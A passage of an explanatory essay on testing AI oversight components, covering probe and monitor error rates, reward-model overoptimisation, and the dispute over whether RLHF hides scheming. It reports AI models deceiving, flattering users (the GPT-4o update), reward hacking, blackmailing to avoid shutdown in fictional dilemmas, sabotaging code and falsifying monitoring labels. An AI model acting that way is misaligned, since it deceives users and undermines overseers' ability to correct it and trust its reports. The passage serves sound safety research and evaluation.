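Sometimes it is hard to establish which label is correct. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines tests of lie detectors for language models. Researchers often build these tests by training a model to make false statements, but a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also found an error in the code that set the threshold for an earlier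 probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

### Cases unlike the training data

Several recent studies have tested classifiers on data from a different source. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from their own datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The held-out accuracy therefore didn't indicate whether a probe would decline moderately or fail almost completely on data from elsewhere.

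*Latent Undertow* (2026) retrained its probes 29 times, each time leaving out a different one of its 29 datasets. It reports the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random bad example higher than a random good one. The AUC was 0.998 on familiar data. On the left-out datasets that contained both kinds of example, the best type of probe averaged 0.918. The averages don't show the worst results, such as an accuracy below 3% on one dataset, which is much worse than guessing. Accuracy was that low because the scores had shifted to the wrong side of the fixed threshold.

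Choosing a classifier by its held-out accuracy can make this problem worse. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry in which a classifier for unsafe content scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test set, which came from a different distribution. The paper calls this the "validation illusion". A team that tries several classifiers and keeps the one with the best held-out score may be keeping the one that best fits the quirks of its own dataset.

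Bad behaviour in deployment can arise differently from the bad behaviour in the test set. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on models they had told to lie, and then on 13 models they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three of the detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the first group and 0.50 to 0.65 on the second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the second group, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

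In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that existing probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. New probe designs fixed the problem with length, but broad generalisation also required more varied training data. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini, so developers can sometimes use a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data to work out what to fix instead of abandoning the component.

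Not every study finds a sharp drop in accuracy on new data. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), safety probes transferred relatively well to three new datasets that differed in style and in what counted as harmful. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that earlier tests of uncertainty probes favoured small shifts in the data, where robustness is easier to achieve, and this may explain some of the disagreement. A developer who reports a good result on new data should therefore say how the new data differ from the old.

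### When violations are rare

Accuracy counts every error the same. Two monitors that each make 20 mistakes on 1,000 transcripts are both 98% accurate, even if one raised 20 false alarms and the other missed 20 violations. When violations are rare, false alarms make up most of the errors, and misses have little effect on accuracy.

In the earlier example of 10 million transcripts with 1,000 violations, a monitor that approved everything was right 99.99% of the time. The table compares it with the developer's monitor, which misses 5% of violations and flags 1% of acceptable transcripts, as it did in the held-out test.

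| | Test set: 2,000 violations in 4,000 transcripts | Real use: 1,000 violations in 10 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the monitor | 97% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of a monitor that never raises an alarm | 50% | 99.99% |
| Share of the monitor's alarms that are real violations | 99% | 0.9% |

In real use the silent monitor is more accurate than the developer's monitor, although it catches no violations and the developer's catches 950. The developer's monitor also raises about 100,000 false alarms. If the reviewers can't get through all the alerts, many of the 950 violations will go unread.

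*Beyond Linear Probes* reports that a simple probe was 86.8% accurate on one of the new datasets. It caught 79% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones, which implies that only about 7% of the examples were harmful. A classifier that flagged nothing would have been about 93% accurate.

The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common violations are, but a component with a high AUC can still miss every violation at a low false positive rate. Suppose 8% of acceptable transcripts score higher than every violation, and the other 92% score lower than every violation. The AUC is then 0.92, but any threshold that flags only 5% of acceptable transcripts will miss every violation.

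Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real case much like this while testing probes that predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. On two other datasets, monitors with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 caught 64% and 72% of bad cases at the 5% setting.

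### What to report instead

A more useful figure is the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which the developer can set based on the reviewers' time. If reviewers can check 10,000 false alarms for every 10 million transcripts, the monitor can flag at most 0.1% of acceptable transcripts, a tenth of its current rate. The developer then raises the threshold until the monitor meets that limit and measures the miss rate, which will probably be more than 5%.

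The violations in this test should come from people who had no part in building the training data, or from a different source. Otherwise the test and the training data may have the same blind spots. It also helps to report each kind of violation separately, for the same reasons as with a clean record, and to give the number of examples of each.

The developer also needs enough acceptable transcripts to set the threshold, because the zero-failure formula applies to false alarms too. Gao calculates that it takes 59 independent acceptable cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. For a rate of 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so the monitor had no threshold and raised no alarms, and reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in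 Large Language Models* (2026) reports how much its probes catch at a 1% false-alarm rate and leaves the entry blank for any test set with fewer than 100 acceptable examples.

The developer also has to state what unit an error rate applies to, such as a single check or a whole task. If a monitor checks an agent at ten points in a task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per check, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks. Reporting only "5% false alarms" would badly mislead readers about how often that happens.

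### Why optimisation changes the question

All the figures so far assume that the component's verdicts don't affect which cases it sees. For a reward model, this assumption is false by design, because RLHF makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-*n* sampling, where a developer generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives top scores to 0.1% of outputs. The chance that at least one of them is among the *n* answers, and so gets selected, is

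1 − 0.999^n

If a reward model wrongly scores one in 1,000 outputs above all the good ones, the chance that it picks a bad answer is 1.6% when it chooses from 16 answers, 63% from 1,000 and almost 100% from 10,000. The fault would barely lower its accuracy on a held-out test of random pairs of outputs, because only about 0.2% of pairs include one of these outputs. The reward model could be 99.8% accurate on the test and still pick a bad answer most of the time when choosing from 1,000 or more.

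Researchers measure this kind of damage as regret, which is how far the optimised model falls short of the best that the same amount of optimisation could have achieved with the true goal. Fluri and colleagues defined it formally for reinforcement learning in 2024. In the example, the regret may be large even though the error is tiny, so low error doesn't guarantee low regret.

Leo Gao (not the Gao of the alarm study), Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and then optimised against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller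 models' scores kept rising.

For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in gold reward fitted the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-*n* this divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant α describes how fast the gain builds up at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into it. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. If choosing the best of 10 gave the highest gold reward, for example, choosing the best of about 740 would be no better than taking a random answer. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

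Larger reward models and more data gave better results. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same held-out loss (a measure of error that takes confidence into account) withstand optimisation equally well. This gives some support to held-out tests, at least for comparing reward models that a team has built in the same way, but the tests don't show when to stop optimising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied that question using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow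 growth. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the useful amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the data. A developer who optimises beyond that amount is relying on distinctions that the reward model had too little data to learn.

The best-of-1,000 example probably exaggerates the danger for policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on outputs the model is very unlikely to produce have little effect on this kind of training. The proof covers a simplified setting, and its guarantee weakens as training goes on. They also show that some errors help. If the reward model gives a mediocre answer too low a score, the language model may avoid settling on that answer and find a better one sooner.

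### How well benchmarks predict the trained model

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on public sets of ranked answers. Whether RLHF produces aligned models is a separate dispute, but one would hope that using a more accurate reward model at least yields a better model after training.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models, which they made different by flipping some of the labels in the training data. They treated each model in turn as the true goal and the others as imperfect proxies for it. Accuracy was correlated with the share of the achievable improvement that the optimised model obtained, with a rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. These correlations are fairly strong, but reward models with similar accuracy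 sometimes led to quite different results. Random label flips are also a simpler kind of error than most reward models have.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, were negatively correlated with how well language models did after training with those reward models.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to improve a language model than a very inaccurate one. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, the language model improves very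 slowly.

They then built a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing together the scores of the reward model that served as the true goal, without changing their order. It improved a language model with 2.8 billion parameters more slowly than several reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the language model's own answers correctly. Accuracy still matters because, with enough training, the gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and may reverse. In best-of-*n* sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

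The same experiments include a case of distribution shift. A reward model trained only on answers from other language models was 76% accurate on such answers but 59% accurate on answers from the model it was meant to train. Another, trained only on that model's answers, was 63% accurate on the other models' answers and 66% accurate on that model's own. A public benchmark would rank the first reward model well ahead, although the second is more accurate on answers from the model being trained.

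*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results when the models were used to choose the best of 16 answers.

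The link to PPO was much weaker in Malik and colleagues' 17 training runs. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models, as long as they came from the same model family as the language model being trained. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different family and often didn't help at all. Malik and colleagues recommend using a top model's training recipe on one's own model instead of using the top model itself.

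In studies from 2026, a reward model's accuracy was still a poor predictor of how well language models trained with it performed. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both training runs, but one language model kept improving while the other got much worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, and found rank correlations with later performance of only 0.03 to 0.37. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted accuracy to ignore errors unlikely to do harm, which usually improved the predictions, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

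A developer who cites a reward model's benchmark score has given reasonable evidence that it can pick the best of a few answers, but rather poor evidence that it will work well in training. A trial training run gives better evidence of that if someone checks the resulting model using a measure independent of the reward model.

### When held-out accuracy is enough

Some components need no more than a good held-out score. Suppose a classifier ranks transcripts for reviewers who will read all of them by the end of the week. The transcripts change little from month to month, and nobody trains the agents on the classifier's scores, so nothing optimises against it. A mistake means someone reads a transcript on Thursday instead of Monday, which is tolerable, and the reviewer can correct the label on the spot. If the classifier's held-out accuracy is 97%, the developer can reasonably use it without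 further tests.

Developers can help keep these conditions in place with an alarm that goes off when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* proposes. The alarm comes with an automatic adjustment, but the adjustment often failed in tests, so a person may still have to step in. The alarm would also probably miss a few dozen new violations with low scores among millions of ordinary transcripts.

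Errors can be corrected quickly without retraining the classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a layer that estimates from the classifier's internal activity which of its verdicts are probably wrong, and reverses some of them. Across three safety classifiers and two datasets, the layer caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. When the inputs drifted, updating this layer was usually enough. The updates need some fresh labels, though, so someone still has to review new cases and decide the right verdicts.

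Reward models fail the condition about optimisation whenever developers train against them, but the amount of optimisation matters. With the faulty reward model in the earlier example, choosing the highest-scoring of four answers would select a wrongly scored one only 0.4% of the time, and a person who reads the answer before using it might catch the error.

The hypothetical developer's monitor is in a worse position if it replaces human approval, because its inputs change with every new model and nobody corrects a miss that goes unnoticed. If the agents can alter a live customer database, a single miss may also do irreversible damage. The developer could restrict the agents to changes that are easy to reverse, which would make errors more tolerable without improving the monitor. To allow changes that are harder to reverse, it would need to test the monitor again on each new model, at a false-alarm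 rate its reviewers can handle.

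## The dispute over whether RLHF is adequate

The dispute over RLHF is similar to the one over the monitor, but larger and angrier. The oversight component in RLHF is the reward model, so failures show up as badly behaved models rather than missed alerts. Models trained with RLHF sometimes flatter their users or make things up, and hardly anyone denies that they misbehave. The dispute is about a worse possibility, that RLHF could leave a model with harmful goals that it hides for as long as people can correct it. Some people think years of mostly good behaviour have made this implausible, and that anyone who still believes in hidden goals should provide evidence. Others think a model with hidden goals would have behaved just as well.

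### Why RLHF seems to have earned trust

The clearest early statements come from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used language models for chat, and are now part of the dispute's history. The first was the essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that it put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. A passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* adds that developers will find it easy to instil human values in an AI, even one that thinks too fast for people to supervise directly.

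Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, then challenged the idea of scheming. A scheming AI plans to gain power for its own ends while deceiving people into thinking it shares theirs. One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument, which they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. On this argument, only a fairly specific set of goals would make a model behave well sincerely, but almost any goal could make a schemer behave well, because good behaviour in training gives it the chance to pursue that goal later. There are therefore many more possible schemers than sincere models, so training will probably produce a schemer.

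Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems gives wrong answers to the others, so by the same reasoning the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. They say the mistake is to treat every possible outcome as equally likely, when training strongly favours some over others.

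They also doubt that a model has goals separate from its behaviour. In their view, "goal" is a label people give to a pattern of behaviour, so a model that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has no hidden goal to worry about. They call the idea of separate goals unfalsifiable speculation and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a newer version of the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that advanced AI will have alien goals. Barnett and colleagues argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare the belief that AI has hidden goals to the belief that a coworker who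 brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everybody. Either could be true, but they think nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

One objection is that the models may not yet be capable enough to scheme. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, answers that they also weren't capable enough to hide scheming from people who read their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen them plan a takeover there. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025, seeing no point in more speculative work of this kind.

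### Why good behaviour may show little

The opposing argument predates ChatGPT. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) considered a single powerful model that developers train on many tasks with human feedback. Such a model learns to do what earns high ratings, which usually means doing the task well but can mean misleading raters when they are mistaken. A model that pursued only high ratings, or some other goal entirely, would still behave well wherever people could check its work. The 2023 survey of open problems with RLHF separated faults that better human feedback could fix from limitations that would need other methods.

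In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but that developers haven't yet encountered the problems likely to make alignment hard. One is that people will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves, without any reliable way to tell whether an answer is good. Another is that a model can behave well for the wrong reasons, which matters once it acts in situations that people can't check.

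In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways the second problem could become catastrophic and gave a probability for each. He revisited them almost two years later.

| How a model might become misaligned | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to create a misaligned model | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
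| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because developers had done little training of this kind |

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. *Returning to ARC* predicts that several kinds of safeguard will fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and adds that no one knows when that will happen. Models have improved quickly, so a judgement that the hard part hasn't arrived needs rechecking with each generation.

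### Cookies, sums and coins

The cookie comparison works because people already know a lot about coworkers. Coworkers have shared food for generations with very few poisonings, so the prior probability of a plot is tiny. AI agents that work for days with little supervision have no comparable history. Barnett and colleagues can point out that models learn from human writing, and they argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as blackmail and flattery, is human rather than alien. This resemblance makes AI less mysterious, but it doesn't make AI safe. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay notes that a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster.

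Belrose and Pope's parody shows that having more possible schemers doesn't make a schemer more likely, but it is less successful as evidence against scheming. A commenter on their essay objects that a network that has only memorised its sums will visibly fail on new ones, while a schemer would get them right because correct answers help it avoid correction. Good performance on new problems therefore rules out memorising but hardly bears on scheming.

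Another commenter describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that supports both sides. The researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, so the AI learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Training can therefore teach an AI the wrong goal when two goals lead to the same behaviour, but a little variety in training can prevent this if somebody knows what to vary.

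Refuting one argument for expecting scheming doesn't bring its probability down to 0.1%, either. Belrose and Pope give some positive reasons to doubt that scheming will occur, such as that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. But even if their 0.1% estimate is right, it doesn't settle whether to rely on RLHF. In the earlier example, where a failure did 1,000 times as much harm as a success did good, the acceptable chance of an inadequate component was also about 0.1%, and human extinction would be far worse than that failure.

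The other side's main premise, that aligned and misaligned models would both behave well, holds only for models that can conceal their goals. Like any clean result, good behaviour is strong evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably have been detected by now. Hubinger says that the misaligned models found by late 2025 stated their bad reasoning openly, so Garriga-Alonso had a good point about models like those. The same record would be weaker evidence for a model that is better at hiding its reasoning or recognising tests.

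### What would change anyone's mind

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain every observation after the fact and never make clear predictions. The complaint has some merit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's goals, because developers trained it to be friendly, but they also list six kinds of misbehaviour as what their theory predicts. By Bayes' theorem, if seeing such misbehaviour makes alien goals more likely, then not seeing it must make alien goals less likely, though Yudkowsky and Soares can dispute by how much.

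The optimists' view is similarly hard to disprove. They can treat good behaviour as evidence that RLHF works, and misbehaviour that the developer fixes as evidence that trial and error works. Barnett and colleagues credit trial and error for the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Failures that nobody notices aren't counted. To make their view testable, the optimists need to name results that would count against it, such as a fix that worked only on the test used to develop it, or a model that had concealed serious misbehaviour through months of real use.

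Worried researchers sometimes change their estimates. Hubinger lowered the first of the three probabilities because larger models trained only to predict text had continued to behave like predictors. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer. Researchers could also test Hubinger's largest estimate by training small models on long tasks that reward gathering money and influence. If those models never tried to resist correction, the estimate should fall.

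The side predicting trouble mostly doesn't say when it will come. A prediction about some unspecified higher level of capability can survive any number of years without trouble. However, examples from ordinary use may be the wrong evidence to ask for. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay points out that some behaviours may appear only in very capable models, and that when researchers do produce them in an artificial scenario, people dismiss the scenario as a toy. Another commenter, replying to Hubinger's essay, argues that evidence on the hard part already exists, because the way developers built today's AI has shown that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation.

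### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

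OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' concerns.

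OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

The A/B test was a poor test for this fault. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new reward signal had pushed the model towards the same kind of approval, so a sycophantic model was about as likely to do well as a sound one. Real use was a much better test and exposed the problem within days. That is evidence for trial and error, but only for faults that users can see, and they would not see that a model was concealing its goals.

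The decision to launch also resembles the one at Morton Thiokol. The testers had a vague worry, and in effect they had to show that the model was unfit. OpenAI has since changed the rule to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and it has committed to acting on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. However, the new rule sets no threshold for how uneasy a tester must be to block a launch.

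### Well behaved in chat only

A model that learns reward hacking gets high scores in training without doing the task as intended. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that a model that had learned reward hacking became misaligned more broadly. RLHF-style training then improved its behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for the same pattern in smaller experiments. They started from an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o on such code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After the second stage, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When its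 instructions asked for the answer as a string of Python code, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of answers.

The gap was far larger when training mixed the insecure code with good conversations from the start. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instructions. On the standard questions, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

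In one version of the simplest example, a model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The others were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. With 100 answers to each of eight standard questions, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers at about 0.4%. That limit is correct for the standard questions but does not apply to prompts about fishing trips.

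These results also weaken Belrose and Pope's point that neural networks tend to learn functions that change little. Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved like different characters depending on seemingly insignificant details of the prompt. This shows that ordinary training can produce the abrupt switch that scheming would need, although the models weren't scheming, since nothing suggests that they were waiting for an opportunity.

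The experiments have clear limits as evidence about RLHF. Dubiński and colleagues trained on example answers instead of using reinforcement learning, chose bad data on purpose, and call the set-up small-scale and artificial. They also tested inoculation prompting, a remedy Anthropic has used in real training, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, to make it less likely to learn a bad character. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated that prompt later, the model gave misaligned answers on other subjects about 22% of the time if a different model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, similar but harmless prompts produced no misaligned answers. The remedy and the 10,000 good conversations both clearly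 helped, but a developer who tested only in chat would overestimate how much.

### Teaching the test and teaching the reasons

Anthropic met a similar problem in its own products. In an earlier study, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, had sometimes taken extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that training had mostly failed to cover this behaviour, rather than encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on chat without tool use, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but wasn't enough for agents.

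Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF, also called the preference model, worked even less well. They think this model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such a setting, so a component good enough to train a chatbot can apparently still be unreliable for judging an agent.

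Transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning did much better, cutting misbehaviour to about 3%, or 1% with nearly three times as much data. A new set of conversations, in which the user faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice, brought the same improvement. This set had about 3 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), compared with 85 million for the largest set of imitation dilemmas.

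| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good actions only | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows would look equally good in a report that gave only these tests. Anthropic also ran a broader automated audit, using situations unlike those in training, and the model trained on advice did better. Direct training on imitation dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour on the held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test,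 but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Other indirect methods also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat exercises, where the tools were of no use, also led to a small but significant improvement on the tests with agents.

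This is good evidence that a correction can work beyond the cases used to develop it, as the optimists' argument requires, and that a developer can't tell from the original test whether it does. Most of the experiments used smaller models and training on example answers, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects with reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but they say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

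### How far correction counts as evidence

Nobody can still defend RLHF as a whole by saying it has no observed failures. Failures have also continued since the early models. In July 2026 Anthropic described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI. The falsified labels are a particular problem for anyone who uses such labels to test whether a monitor works.

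A failure that a developer found and fixed can be better evidence than a clean record, because it shows that somebody was looking and lets the developer measure behaviour before and after the fix. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) lists worrying behaviour in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, including cheating on coding tests and high rates of deception in evaluations, but still thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable. Barnett and colleagues' prediction that developers can learn from mistakes has held up fairly well for mistakes of this kind.

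But developers can fix only the failures they find. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o, and researchers can recognise blackmail in a transcript. Hubinger expects serious trouble when people can no longer recognise bad behaviour by reading it, so successfully fixing many recognisable failures hardly tests that prediction. Passing a set of tests also gradually becomes less informative if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes them. And a fix may not last. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which reports on AI agents that worked on ten such failures, notes that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

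Whether RLHF is adequate therefore depends on what the model is used for. For chat, where users see most faults and a company can restore an old version in a day, the record of use and correction is decent support, and a critic who wants RLHF withdrawn should point to a harm that this process misses. A developer who wants to give agents wider permissions can't rely on that record and needs results from agentic tasks, including audits that it kept out of training and didn't use to choose the fix. People who think hidden goals are likely also need evidence, because showing that good behaviour is weak evidence against such goals doesn't show that they exist. Hubinger's probabilities and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are personal judgements.

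The evidence needed also grows as developers give models more to do. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that alignment hasn't improved as fast as the stakes have risen. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but each incident does three times as much harm, the expected harm for the same number of tasks is 50% higher.

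## Precaution and rules that make developers show safety

Regulators of chemicals, drugs and pollution have long had to act before anyone could show how dangerous a substance was. Much of the debate about how they should act concerns the precautionary principle, which people often summarise as "better safe than sorry". The principle has a weak form and a strong one, and only the strong one assigns a burden of proof.

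The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. As the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity* page quotes it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A developer who accepted this principle couldn't ignore a serious worry about its monitor just because nobody had found a miss.

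The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, calls for precautions even where cause and effect aren't fully established, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public. It also calls for examining all the alternatives, including no action.

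The Wingspread Statement doesn't set a standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a common misconception that proponents would have to prove safety with absolute certainty. Proponents have to prove safety to some threshold, just as their opponents previously had to prove harm to some threshold. One practical reason for the reversal, according to the same article, is that makers may deliberately avoid gathering information about a product that counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. A developer whose monitor has no known misses might likewise avoid looking for them if critics had to find the first one.

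### Sunstein's objection

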